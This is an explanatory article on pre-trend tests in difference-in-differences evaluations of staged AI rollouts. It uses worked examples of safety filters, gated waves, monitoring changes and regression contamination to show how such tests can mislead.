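# Pre-trend tests in evaluations of staged AI deployments, and the bias that testing introduces

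## Staged rollouts, difference-in-differences and the pre-trend test

A pre-trend test is a statistical check on difference-in-differences, a method social scientists use to estimate the effect of an intervention that nobody assigned at random. The method takes the change over time in a group that received the intervention and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that had not received it. The result equals the effect only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the intervention, which nobody can observe. Evaluators therefore check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the launch, reasoning that if they did, they would probably have continued to do so.

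The practice is common in economics. Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* found 70 papers in three leading journals, from 2014 to mid-2018, that plot their estimates before and after a change to check for diverging trends. The method also suits AI systems, because developers often release a new system or safety measure to some users before others.

### Why AI releases come in waves

A staged rollout is a deployment that reaches different groups at different times. A wave is the set of groups that receive the system or measure at the same time.

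Regulation is one reason to stage a rollout. ChatGPT's age-prediction system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age and the hours when its owner is active. If the owner is probably under 18, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the launch on consumer plans in January 2026, with the EU to follow some weeks later "to account for regional requirements".

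Developers also stage releases because they worry about risk. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 customers the administration had approved, and expected to widen access within weeks. OpenAI also cited its own uncertainty about unforeseen risks as a reason for a phased release (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). Computing capacity can limit access too. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how OpenAI stopped opening new accounts on its $200 plan while it added capacity to meet demand for its Astra model.

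Software engineers routinely stage releases to catch faults before they reach every user. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large services, defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. Engineers call the servers or users that get the new version "the canary" and those still on the old version "the control".

Users who are still waiting for the system look like a ready-made control group. They use the same product in the same months, so a news event or an update to the underlying model can affect both groups. The developer already logs the same outcomes for them. They will also receive the system eventually, which probably makes them more like the first wave than people who would never use it. *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) uses the same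 kind of variation to study American divorce law. Between 1969 and 1985, a series of states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. The study compares divorce rates in those states with rates in states that had not yet done so or never did.

The comparison is not an experiment because the launch order was not random, so whatever put some regions first may also affect how their outcomes change. The comparison also lasts only until the later group's launch, which left a few weeks in the case of age prediction.

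### The estimate with two groups and two periods

In a staged rollout, one group of regions might receive a safety measure in the first wave while another group is still waiting for it. An evaluator observes both groups in month 0, the last month before the launch, and in month 1, the first month after it.

Every region has two potential outcomes in each month: Y(on), the outcome with the measure in place, and Y(off), the outcome without it. Only one of the two ever occurs. The quantity of interest is the average effect on the treated, which is the mean difference between the two potential outcomes in the regions that received the measure:

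τ = E[Y₁(on) − Y₁(off) | first wave]

E is the average over the group specified to the right of the bar, and the subscript gives the month. The definition covers only the first wave. A measure that works well there may work better or worse in later regions.

Two assumptions connect the potential outcomes to the data. The first, no anticipation, means that the measure has no effect before it goes live, so the first wave's outcome in month 0 is the one it would have had without the measure. This assumption could fail for age prediction, because OpenAI published its plans before the launch and a teenager who had read them could have changed their stated age in advance. The second, no spillovers, means that one region's outcome does not depend on whether another region has the measure. A user who is refused an answer in one region and gets it through an account in another would violate this assumption.

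The difference-in-differences estimate is the first wave's change minus the later group's change. In terms of averages:

DiD = (E[Y₁ | first wave] − E[Y₀ | first wave]) − (E[Y₁ | later] − E[Y₀ | later])

Now replace each observed outcome with the potential outcome behind it. The first wave has the measure in month 1, so its outcome there is Y₁(on). The other three averages are all outcomes without the measure; in the case of the first wave in month 0, this step uses no anticipation. Then add and subtract E[Y₁(off) | first wave], the average that nobody can observe, and collect the terms:

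DiD = E[Y₁(on) − Y₁(off) | first wave] + (E[Y₁(off) − Y₀(off) | first wave] − E[Y₁(off) − Y₀(off) | later])

The first term is τ. The part in round brackets is the differential trend, δ: the difference in change between the groups that would have occurred without the deployment. The estimate is therefore, apart from sampling noise,

DiD = τ + δ

Parallel trends is the assumption that δ is zero. If it holds, the estimate is right on average. Otherwise the estimate is biased by δ, and data from these two months cannot separate δ from the measure's effect. Suppose harmful-response reports fall by two more in the first wave than elsewhere. The measure may have prevented two reports with δ at zero, had no effect with δ at −2, or added one report with δ at −3.

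Parallel trends can hold even when the groups are not alike. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, give a simple model in which it holds. In this model, the outcome without treatment is the sum of a constant for each unit, a time effect that all units share, and noise whose average does not depend on who gets treated. A developer could send a filter first to the regions with the most harmful content and still satisfy the model, because a permanent gap in level cancels when the evaluator subtracts month 0 from month 1. Choosing regions where harmful content is rising fastest would generally violate the model.

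The assumption also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose that, with no filter anywhere, reports halve in both groups, from 40 to 20 in one and from 30 to 15 in the other. The groups move in parallel in percentage terms, but one falls by 20 reports and the other by 15, a differential trend of −5. Logarithms track proportional change, and Abadie and colleagues stress that parallel trends in the logarithm of an outcome rule out parallel trends in the outcome itself. An evaluator has to decide which version of the assumption is credible, and the choice can change the result.

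### Event-study coefficients

With more months of data, the evaluator can repeat the subtraction for each of them. The event-study coefficient for month t, written βₜ, is the gap between the first wave and the later group in month t minus the gap in month 0. The coefficient for month 0 is zero by construction. (Many authors, Abadie and colleagues among them, number the launch period 0, which makes their reference period −1.)

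Some month has to serve as the reference, because the groups may differ permanently in level and only changes in the gap from a starting point are informative. Abadie and colleagues explain the same requirement in terms of regression. A full set of indicators for time before and after launch adds up to an indicator for belonging to a treated group, which the regression's constants for each unit already account for. They advise evaluators to choose the reference period deliberately, because statistical software will otherwise select one without notice.

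Plotting the coefficients can reveal effects that a single average hides. In the divorce data, the simple difference-in-differences estimate was −0.22 divorces per 1,000 people a year with a standard error of 0.16, which is not distinguishable from zero. The event study showed that divorce rates rose by around 0.3 per 1,000 in the first seven years after a reform and ended up roughly 0.4 below where they would have been without it. Abadie and colleagues suggest that couples whom the old law had held together separated first, and the rate then settled at a lower level.

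The coefficients before launch have another use. The derivation above applies to every month, so each coefficient is again the sum of an effect and a differential trend, both relative to month 0:

βₜ = τₜ + δₜ

Under no anticipation, the effect τₜ is zero in the months before launch. The pre-launch coefficients therefore measure only the differential trend δₜ, with some noise, while the post-launch coefficients combine that trend with the effect.

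A pre-trend test checks whether the pre-launch coefficients are zero. In the version Roth analyses, a dataset passes if every estimated coefficient lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero. If a true coefficient is zero and its estimate is normally distributed, the estimate falls outside this range only one time in 20. An estimate outside the range suggests either that the groups were already diverging or that people reacted to the launch before it happened. If the dataset passes, evaluators commonly report the post-launch estimate as the effect.

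### A filter that does nothing

In an invented example, a developer switches on a safety filter in its first-wave regions, and an evaluator tracks harmful-response reports per 10,000 conversations. The data cover the last two months before launch and the first month after. They yield one pre-launch and one post-launch coefficient, both relative to the last month before launch. Each coefficient has a standard error of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5.

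The filter has no effect. But reports in the first-wave regions were already falling by 1.96 a month relative to the other regions, and they keep falling at that rate. If reports in the other regions hold steady at 30, and reports in the first-wave regions are at 40 in the last month before launch, the expected values are as follows.

| | Month −1 | Month 0 (reference) | Month 1 (filter live) |
|---|---|---|---|
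| First-wave regions | 41.96 | 40 | 38.04 |
| Other regions | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Gap | 11.96 | 10 | 8.04 |
| Expected coefficient | +1.96 | 0 | −1.96 |

The coefficient before launch is positive because the gap was larger a month earlier. The coefficient after launch is the difference-in-differences estimate. By the formula above, it equals a true effect of zero plus a differential trend of −1.96, so a filter with no effect appears to prevent about two reports in every 10,000 conversations. An evaluator whose estimate exactly matched its expected value would report a 95% confidence interval from −3.92 to 0.

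Without noise, the three coefficients would lie on a straight line through the launch date, and anyone who plotted them would doubt the filter's effect. But with a standard error of 1, either estimated coefficient can easily differ from its expected value by a full report. The expected pre-launch coefficient is on the edge of the band, 1.96 standard errors from zero, so noise will push the estimate outside the band in some launches and inside it in others. When the estimate falls inside, the evaluator sees no significant pre-trend.

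The noise in the two coefficients is correlated because both use the same reference month. If eₜ is the noise in the gap in month t, the coefficient before launch contains e₋₁ − e₀ and the one after launch contains e₁ − e₀. Suppose the noise has the same variance v in every month and is uncorrelated between months. Each coefficient then has variance 2v, since it combines the noise of two months. They share only e₀, so their covariance is v and their correlation is v divided by 2v, or 0.5, as Roth derives for the standard case. In the filter example, each coefficient has a variance of 1, so v is 0.5.

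The value of one half depends on those assumptions. If a fraction r of each month's noise carries over into the next, the correlation becomes (1 − r)/2, so an r of 0.4 would reduce it to 0.3. The correlation stays positive as long as r is less than 1.

Suppose that, by chance, the first-wave regions record one extra report per 10,000 conversations in month 0, the reference month, and that there is no other noise. The gap in that month is then 11 instead of 10, so both coefficients drop by one. The coefficient before launch falls from 1.96 to 0.96, well inside the band, and the launch passes the test. The coefficient after launch falls from −1.96 to −2.96, which makes the useless filter look even more effective.

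Abadie and colleagues consider pre-testing "usually a good idea—but not always", and the filter example raises two questions about it. The test measures the differential trend before launch, but the bias in the estimate comes from the differential trend after launch. What can evaluators infer about the later trend from a passed test? And if they report an effect only when the launch has passed, how does that selection affect the estimate and its confidence interval?

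## Finding out how the rollout was ordered, and what a passed test can show

How much the months before launch reveal about the months after it depends largely on how the developer chose the groups that went first.

### Parallel before launch, parallel after launch

Parallel trends before an intervention make parallel trends afterwards more plausible, but Kahn-Lang and Lang (2019) argue in *The promise and pitfalls of differences-in-differences* that the former are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the latter.

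Kahn-Lang and Lang use the heights of boys and girls to show that parallel trends before an intervention do not guarantee that the trends would have stayed parallel without it. They plot height against age in months, without labelling the outcome or the groups. The lines rise together for about 135 months, separate slightly, and then diverge sharply at around month 160. A researcher who had read that an intervention reached only one of the groups in month 160 would probably credit it with the divergence. But girls reach puberty earlier, so the long parallel history gave no reason to expect parallel growth in the teenage years.

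Parallel trends before launch are also not necessary for an unbiased estimate. Suppose a feature that attracts many harmful-response reports is out of service in the first-wave regions in month −1, and reports there fall by three for that month only. The coefficient for month −1 is then −3, and the launch may well fail the test. But months 0 and 1 are both normal, so the estimate that compares them is unbiased.

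Looking further back does not settle whether the groups would have followed parallel trends. Kearney and Levine estimated that *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV series, reduced teen births by 4.3%. They compared areas that had more and fewer MTV viewers before the series began, and their data passed a pre-trend test. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner reanalysed the case. According to the World Bank's Development Impact blog, the test rejected parallel trends over a longer period, and the effect disappeared when they allowed for separate time trends by ethnic composition or unemployment. In the height data, however, the longer history is misleading. Kahn-Lang and Lang therefore advise researchers to ask why the groups started at different levels, and whether the same cause would also make them change differently.

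For a television audience, that question may have no clear answer. In a staged rollout, somebody chose the order and can usually explain it.

### What the developer knew when it chose

Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, derive an exact condition. Let ω stand for the information that the developer used to choose the first wave. Under mild technical assumptions, parallel trends hold for every rule based on ω if and only if ω does not help to predict how the outcome would change without the measure:

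E[Y₁(off) − Y₀(off) | ω] = E[Y₁(off) − Y₀(off)]

Regions chosen on the basis of ω have the same expected change as the rest if the condition holds. Otherwise, a developer could fill the first wave with regions whose predicted change is below average, and the trends would diverge. The proof uses essentially this selection rule.

The condition covers every rule because evaluators often know what a developer looked at but not how it weighed the information. A particular rule can still produce parallel trends by coincidence. In one of the paper's simulations, this happened only when the decision-makers' patience and the correlation between successive shocks took very specific values, which an evaluator could not safely assume.

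The more the developer knew when it ordered the rollout, the more demanding the parallel trends condition becomes. If the developer could have used any information, including what was about to happen, the condition requires that outcomes without the measure always change by the same amount in every region. That is implausible for almost any outcome worth studying, so an evaluator has to argue that the developer used less information.

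Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2026) extend the analysis to the pre-trend test in *When should pre-trends be parallel?* They start from the same model as Roth and colleagues but let the choice of regions depend on the noise, which they call a shock and write as εₜ. They then ask when the trends will be parallel both before and after launch.

If the developer chose on fixed traits alone, such as a region's language or legal system, the condition is

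E[ε₋₁ | traits] = E[ε₀ | traits] = E[ε₁ | traits]

Regions with given traits must have the same average shock in each month, a standard assumption in such models. A pre-trend test can provide evidence on this, because a trait that pushes outcomes in one direction after launch would often have done so before.

If the developer also used the shocks before launch, the condition has two parts. The best forecast of ε₁ must be ε₀, and ε₋₁ must equal ε₀, so nothing specific to a region can have changed between the two months before launch. Real data will almost never satisfy the second part. But parallel trends after launch require only the first, so evaluators who insist on a passed test may throw out valid comparisons.

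All of this assumes that outcomes follow the same model before and after launch. Ghanem and colleagues describe their results as a best case for the test, because the test is uninformative when the model can change without restriction at launch.

### The most ready teams first

A company might give a coding assistant first to the teams with the most experienced engineers. Experience changes slowly, so this is close to choosing teams by a fixed trait. If experienced teams complete more tasks than the others but their lead is constant, the expected coefficients before launch are zero. If their lead is already growing by two tasks a month, the coefficients rise by two a month before launch, and the same drift adds two tasks to the first post-launch estimate. The pre-launch data are useful here because the same cause operates before and after launch, although a test with low power could still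 miss the drift.

"Ready" can also describe a team's situation in a particular month. A team that has just finished a large project has time to learn a new tool, and for the same reason it may be completing few tasks. Its output would recover even without the assistant. Output in the reference month is then unusually low, so the coefficients are positive both before and after launch.

Pre-trend tests can also miss the bias that arises when teams volunteer. Suppose teams expecting a busy month ask for the assistant first, and would have completed five more tasks that month without it. If their earlier months were typical, the pre-launch coefficients have an expected value of zero, but the post-launch estimate is too high by five tasks. Ghanem and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case, in which units choose treatment because they know how much they will gain from it. If that gain depends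 on the coming month's shock and shocks are unrelated over time, trends are parallel before launch but generally not afterwards.

### Places with a recent surge of incidents first

Developers have good reason to deploy a safety measure where incidents have just risen. But an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, with or without the measure. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

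Economists encountered this problem in studies of job training. Marx, Tamer and Tang (2022), in *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices*, recall that Ashenfelter found in 1978 that trainees' earnings had typically fallen in the year before they enrolled, a pattern now known as Ashenfelter's dip. This did not surprise Ashenfelter, because the Department of Labor had instructions to enrol unemployed workers. If the trainees' earnings would have recovered anyway, comparing them with other workers makes the recovery look like an effect of the training.

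Marx and colleagues also analyse an extreme version, in which everyone who is unemployed enters training and nobody else does. The trainees' employment rate starts at zero and can only rise, while the other group's starts at 100% and can only fall. Without training, the two rates would move in parallel only if nobody's employment status changed. If 10% of the unemployed would have found work without training and 5% of the employed would have lost it, the trends differ by 15 percentage points, and training that has no effect appears to raise employment by that amount.

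In a rollout, the outcome rises before treatment instead of dipping. Suppose first-wave regions normally have 40 harmful-response reports per 10,000 conversations and the other regions have 30. In month 0, the first-wave rate rises by four. The developer then switches on a filter in those regions, but it has no effect. The table gives the expected values if the rise lasts one month and if it is permanent.

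| | Month −3 | Month −2 | Month −1 | Month 0 (reference) | Month 1 (filter live) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| First-wave regions, one-month spike | 40 | 40 | 40 | 44 | 40 |
| Expected coefficient | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| First-wave regions, permanent rise | 40 | 40 | 40 | 44 | 44 |
| Expected coefficient | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

With a one-month spike, the useless filter appears to prevent four reports. The pre-launch coefficients also have an expected value of −4, because every other month looks low next to month 0. If noise from other sources gives each coefficient a standard error of 2.5, the expected t-statistic is −1.6, inside the usual band of ±1.96. With one pre-launch coefficient, the evaluation would therefore pass the test in 64% of launches. With all three pre-launch coefficients, and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it would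 pass in 40%. The post-launch estimate has the same expected t-statistic, so in 36% of launches the filter would appear to reduce reports by a statistically significant amount.

The permanent rise produces the same pre-launch data as the temporary spike, so no test on those months can distinguish them, but the estimate is unbiased when the rise is permanent. In general, if a fraction r of the spike carries over into the next month, the bias is −4(1 − r). For the permanent rise, r equals 1 and the best forecast of the next shock is the current one, so Ghanem and colleagues would expect a valid comparison to fail the test.

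Using month −1 as the reference instead would remove the bias caused by a one-month spike, but would introduce a bias of +4 if the rise is permanent. The evaluator has to find out what caused the surge, or measure how quickly earlier spikes faded in regions that had no filter at the time.

*Selection and parallel trends* gives a related calculation. If outcomes without treatment drift back towards a common average, and selection used only information from before treatment, the bias is the gap between the groups just before treatment multiplied by the share of that gap that would have closed without treatment. For example, if the group that gets a filter starts with 10 more reports than the other group, and a fifth of that gap would have closed within a month anyway, a useless filter appears to prevent two reports. Ghanem and colleagues tried this approach on an American job-training programme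 whose true effect is known from a randomised experiment, and it gave the correct direction of the bias. Adjusting for participants' characteristics narrowed the initial gap and reduced the estimated bias.

The test gets worse if developers average over two months to avoid reacting to one bad month. Suppose the developer picks regions by their average in months −1 and 0, and the chosen regions are four reports above normal in both. The coefficient for month −1 then has an expected value of zero, and the post-launch coefficient has an expected value of −4. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods* (2024) proves more generally that when outcomes depend on their own past values and the selection rule treats pre-launch outcomes symmetrically, trends can be exactly parallel before launch but are generally not parallel after it. In this example, data from month −2 or earlier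 would reveal the problem, because those coefficients are −4, but an evaluator with only two months of pre-launch data could not detect it.

Incidents can also set the timing of a safety measure. Suppose a company's driverless cars cause several dangerous incidents on freeways within a few weeks, and the company then pauses freeway rides nationwide but continues service on city streets.

An evaluator who used the weeks before the pause as the reference period would be comparing against an unusually bad period. A nationwide pause would also leave no freeway service elsewhere for comparison. City-street rides would continue, but the pause could affect them too, because some freeway passengers would probably switch to slower routes through the city.

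### The next wave only if the last one went well

In many rollouts, including canary releases, the developer checks the results of one wave before releasing the system to the next. How this affects the comparison depends on whose outcomes the developer checks.

Marx and colleagues model a decision-maker who learns from experience and can keep the status quo or try something new. Parallel trends can hold if the decision-maker learns only about the new option, and only by using it. They generally fail if recent outcomes under the status quo also influence the choice, because this is another form of selection on past outcomes. Choosing early adopters in order to learn from them does not by itself violate parallel trends, because their results do not exist yet when the choice is made. In the model, each unit decides for itself from its own history, so applying it to a developer that decides for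 every region requires some care.

A gate that depends on the waiting regions' own outcomes resembles the harmful case. Suppose the developer launches in a region only after a quiet month, and the first regions to qualify were four reports below normal in month 0. If reports then return to normal, the coefficients are +4 both before and after launch, and a filter that has no effect appears to do harm.

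Most gates depend on how the system performed where it was already running. The developer therefore did not choose the next wave for its own recent outcomes, so there is less reason to worry about comparing that wave with regions still waiting. But this kind of gate distorts the estimate for the wave whose results opened it. Suppose the filter has no effect, there is no differential trend, and the estimated coefficients have a standard error of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The developer continues if the first post-launch estimate is below zero, which happens half the time. Among the rollouts that continue, that estimate averages −0.8 reports per 10,000 conversations. An evaluator who reviews only completed rollouts would conclude that the filter prevents almost one report per 10,000 conversations.

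A pre-trend test does not detect this. Among the rollouts that continue, the single pre-launch coefficient averages −0.4, because it shares the reference month with the estimate that opened the gate. But the launch still passes the test exactly 95% of the time. Reversing all the signs in a dataset where the gate opens gives an equally likely dataset where it stays shut. The pre-launch coefficients in the two datasets are equally far from zero, so the gate does not change how often they fall outside the band.

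Some gates depend on volume alone. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system issue prescriptions and loosens oversight as the number of patients grows. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

A patient count is harder to influence than a judgement about whether things went well, and it does not respond to a bad week, but it does depend on demand. If several clinics adopted the same schedule, those with the fastest-growing demand would reach 100 patients first, and their weekly number of side effects would be rising faster for that reason alone. The coefficients for the weekly total would then show a slope before the change in oversight, though side effects per patient would be less affected. Within a single clinic, the schedule moves all new patients to the next stage together, so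 an evaluator would need a comparison group from outside the clinic.

### A launch that coincides with another change

Suppose the first-wave regions also receive a model update on the day the filter goes live, and the update lowers harmful-response reports by three. The differential trend is then zero in every month before launch and −3 afterwards. Each pre-launch coefficient has an expected value of zero, but the post-launch coefficient estimates the filter's effect minus three.

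The test therefore rejects only by chance. With one pre-launch coefficient, it rejects 5% of the time, as it would if there had been no update. An update that removed 30 reports would not change that rate, and neither would a thousand times more data, since greater precision only narrows the estimates around zero. The series *16 and Pregnant* began during the onset of the Great Recession, which affected different parts of the United States differently. Kahn-Lang and Lang regard this as a valid concern whatever the pre-trends look like.

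Koumou and Tsyawo (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units*, call pre-trend tests "completely incapable" of detecting violations that begin after treatment. They propose a test that uses a second comparison group. If both groups satisfy parallel trends, the two estimates should differ only by noise. Their test needs many periods before and after treatment because it is designed for studies with very few units.

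Agreement between the two comparisons is reassuring only if the update reached at least one comparison group. If it reached only the first-wave regions, both comparisons give the filter's effect minus three, so the estimates match but are wrong. If only one comparison group received the update, without the filter, the estimate based on that group is correct and differs from the other by three. An evaluator who suspects a simultaneous update should therefore look for regions that received the update but not the filter.

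A new monitoring tool can cause the same problem without changing what users experience. Suppose the first-wave regions have 30 harmful responses per 10,000 conversations, and reviewers find 60% of them, or 18. A filter reduces the true number to 24, but a detection tool launched with it finds 90% of those, or about 22. Recorded incidents rise even though the filter has prevented a fifth of the harmful responses. Again, nothing unusual appears in the pre-period.

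A schedule that loosens physicians' oversight of an AI prescriber creates the opposite kind of change. Suppose 2% of its prescriptions contain an error and physicians catch every error in the prescriptions they review. If they review all 200 prescriptions in a week, they find four errors on average. When they later review only a random sample of 50, they find one on average. An evaluator who counted errors would conclude that lighter oversight had made the system safer. Dividing the errors found by the number of prescriptions reviewed gives an average of 2% in both stages.

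The difficulty extends beyond difference-in-differences. *On the Informativeness of Specification Tests for Estimator Validity* (Sueishi, 2026) studies small departures from models that impose more restrictions than are needed to estimate the quantity of interest. It shows that the component of a departure that standard tests can detect is separate from the component that biases the most precise estimator. A test result is therefore informative about bias only if the researcher assumes a link between the two components, and the data cannot confirm that link. The theorem does not apply directly to the simple difference-in-differences estimate, which is not generally the most precise one. But an evaluator who relies on a pre-trend test makes the same kind of assumption, that anything other than the deployment that would make the groups' outcomes diverge after launch was already doing so before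 it.

### Records to request

The developer's records are the best evidence for or against that assumption. An evaluator should ask for them before looking at the coefficients, because it is easy to find a reason for a pattern one has already seen. The most useful are:

- Documents from the time of the decision that give the criteria for the first wave, the months of data the developer consulted, and the regions it considered but left for later.
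- The planned and actual launch dates of each wave, with the reason for every change. If the developer moved a region forward after an incident, the evaluator should treat it as a surge case even if the original plan ranked regions by readiness.
- Incident logs for all regions, including those still waiting, that go back far enough to show how quickly earlier spikes faded.
- The metric and threshold at each gate, whose outcomes the developer checked, and the result of every decision, including those that stopped a rollout.
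- A dated list, by region, of model updates, policy changes, price changes and anything else that could affect the outcome.
- The history of how staff measured the outcome, such as the share of cases they reviewed, their instructions, and the version of any detection tool.
- The dates on which users or teams learned of the launch, and the names of teams that asked to go early or late.
- Monthly values, before and after launch, of anything the evaluator plans to adjust for, such as the share of new users.

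The last item matters because adjusting only for values from before launch can mislead. Suppose reports depend on the current share of new users, and this share grows faster in the first-wave regions after launch. Ghanem and colleagues (2026) show that trends can then be parallel before launch and diverge afterwards, even if the developer chose regions based on fixed traits. Adjusting for the later values helps, as long as the measure itself does not affect them. A filter that drives new users away would affect them.

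If nobody wrote the reasons down, the evaluator can interview the people who made the decision. Ghanem and colleagues (2022) draw on a survey that asked American governors why they supported expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The governors' reasons included their states' health outcomes, so an evaluation of the expansion that uses those outcomes could be biased. If the developer drew the order by lot, a record of the draw is enough to settle the question of selection, but the evaluator still needs the list of simultaneous changes.

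## Running the pre-trend test on a staged rollout

An evaluator who knows how the developer ordered the rollout still has to make a series of choices to run the test. Several of these choices can turn a pass into a failure on the same data, so the evaluator should write them all down before looking at any coefficients.

### Outcome and scale

Whether trends are parallel depends on the scale of measurement, so the test result does too. Suppose that between months −1 and 0, harmful-response reports rise from 20 to 24 per 10,000 conversations in the first-wave regions and from 10 to 12 elsewhere. Reports grow by 20% in both groups, so the gap in logarithms is constant and the coefficient for month −1 is zero. But the gap in levels widens from 10 to 12, so the coefficient is −2, and with enough data the test rejects parallel trends.

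The right scale depends on how events change the outcome. Logarithms are more credible if a news event or a new feature raises reports in proportion to their usual number, while levels are more credible if it adds about the same number everywhere. Abadie and colleagues concede that analysts rarely have a clear theoretical or institutional reason to prefer one scale. Logarithms are also undefined when a small region has a month with no reports, and replacing zeros with a small positive number can change the result.

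The scale doesn't matter under a stronger condition called parallel distributions. This condition holds if the share of units below any given value would have changed by the same amount in every group without the deployment. An evaluator can probe it by repeating the test on several versions of the outcome, such as the share of accounts with no reports and the share with more than five. Abadie and colleagues did something similar for American minimum wages, using household income, its logarithm and two indicators of low income, and found little sign of pre-trends in any of them.

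### Time unit

If a filter goes live on the 20th, that calendar month mixes treated and untreated days, so it is not a clean reference month or a clean first month of treatment. Using weeks instead would avoid most of this problem, but it would produce more coefficients, each with more noise. A year of data before launch gives 11 monthly pre-launch coefficients or 51 weekly ones.

Coarse time units can also distort the estimated effect in ways that a pre-trend test does not reveal. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) re-examined the tax rebates that American households received in different weeks of 2008. An earlier analysis had grouped the weeks into four-week "months" and assumed a constant effect within each. It implied that households spent an extra $60.5 over three months (standard error 25.7). Estimating a separate coefficient for each week reduced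 this to $26.8 (standard error 21.4). Spending had jumped in the first weeks and then faded, and the grouped regression gave the first weeks a very large weight and some later weeks a negative one. The data showed no significant pre-trend. It is safer to estimate at the finest unit for which the launch dates are accurate and average the coefficients afterwards.

### Reference period

The regression needs only one reference month if some regions never receive the system during the period the data cover. In many rollouts every region eventually receives it, and the regression then needs a second restriction. This is because months since launch equal the calendar month minus the launch month, so coefficients that rise by the same amount every month fit the data exactly as well as a trend common to all regions combined with fixed differences between waves.

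Abadie and colleagues show how much the second restriction can matter. They dropped the states that never reformed their divorce laws, then set to zero either the coefficient for two years before the reform or the one for 27 years before. Changing which coefficient they set to zero rotated the whole path of estimates around the reference year. When they put the never-reforming states back, the choice made no visible difference.

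If an evaluator has to fix a second coefficient, one for a month far from launch is usually safer. If the true coefficient for month −1 is one report, setting it to zero tilts the path by one report a month, while the same mistake in month −12 tilts it by a twelfth of that. The evaluator can instead end the data just before the last wave's launch, so that this wave serves as the untreated group. Abraham and Sun (2018) do this in the estimator they propose in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*.

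### Comparison group

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, compare each wave with units that never receive the treatment or, if all units eventually do, with units that have not received it yet. Evaluators of AI rollouts will often have only the second group, which shrinks with every launch. The pre-trend test should use the same regions as the estimate. If only the final wave is still untreated six months after the first launch, the six-month effect is estimated by comparing the first wave with that wave alone. Parallel trends between the first wave and all later waves combined would then only weakly support that estimate.

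Regions that already have the system are a poor comparison group because its effect may still be growing there. Abadie and colleagues give an example with two states and three periods. One state adopts a policy in period 2 and the other in period 3. The effect is 1 in the first period of treatment and 4 in the second, and nothing else changes. A regression with a single treatment indicator estimates the effect as −0.5. It averages a valid comparison, which gives 1, with one that uses the early adopter as the control for the late one. The second comparison gives −2 because the late adopter gains 1 while the early adopter gains 3.

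An evaluator can also give more weight to regions still waiting for the rollout that resemble the first wave. Callaway and Sant'Anna did this in a study of minimum wages and teenage employment. They rejected parallel trends without the weighting and still found evidence against them with it.

### How later effects contaminate pre-launch coefficients

Evaluators commonly estimate event-study coefficients with a two-way fixed-effects regression. It contains a constant for each region, a constant for each calendar month, and a coefficient, shared by all waves, for each number of months before or after launch. If the system's effect differs between waves, no single set of coefficients fits them all, and part of the resulting error goes into the coefficients for the months before launch.

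In the next example, three equal-sized groups of regions have no differential trend. The first wave gets a filter in February, and the second wave gets it in March. The filter prevents ten reports in the first wave and five in the second.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Second wave | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| No filter | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Each wave's reference month is the last month before its launch, so the only pre-launch coefficient is the second wave's in January. The regression gives −2 for this coefficient, although it should be zero because neither the second wave nor the regions without a filter changed between January and February.

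The error arises because both waves share one coefficient for the launch month. Least squares sets it to −7.5, halfway between the two true effects. That value predicts too many reports for the first wave in February and too few for the second wave in March, and the regression reduces those errors by shifting the constants for regions and months. The shifted constants alone would make the prediction for the second wave in January two reports too high. The pre-launch coefficient affects only that prediction, so least squares sets it to −2, which removes the excess.

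Contamination can also hide a real pre-trend. If the second wave had recorded 37 reports in January, its reports would have been falling before launch, but the estimated coefficient would be exactly zero.

Abraham and Sun proved the general result that, even with parallel trends and no anticipation, the pre-launch coefficients approach a combination of post-launch effects as the sample grows. These coefficients approach zero if the effect at each distance from launch is the same in every wave. According to *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (2021), this contamination remains a concern even when launch timing is random.

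The errors can be large enough to reverse the test's result. *Pre-Testing in a DiD Setup using the did Package* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2026) simulates about 7,000 units over four periods, with parallel trends throughout. When all groups had the same effects, the two pre-launch coefficients were 0.04 and 0.02, and neither was significant. When early adopters benefited more, the coefficients rose to 0.94 and 0.42, each more than eight standard errors from zero. On the same data, a test based on separate estimates for each group did not reject parallel trends (p = 0.79).

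Those separate estimates avoid contamination because each is a simple difference-in-differences for one wave in one month, with only untreated units as controls. In the example above, the second wave's January estimate is (35 − 35) − (30 − 30), which is zero. The evaluator then averages the estimates with weights chosen in advance.

Borusyak and colleagues avoid this problem in another way. They estimate the region and month constants from untreated observations only, use them to predict each treated region's outcome without treatment, and subtract the prediction from the actual outcome. Their pre-trend test is a separate regression with an added indicator for each of the last few months before launch. It also uses only untreated observations, so effects that occur after launch cannot influence it. Under strict assumptions about the noise, the test result is also unrelated to the estimated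 effect, which matters if evaluators report the estimate only when the test passes. Including too many indicators can leave the test with little power against the violations that cause the most bias.

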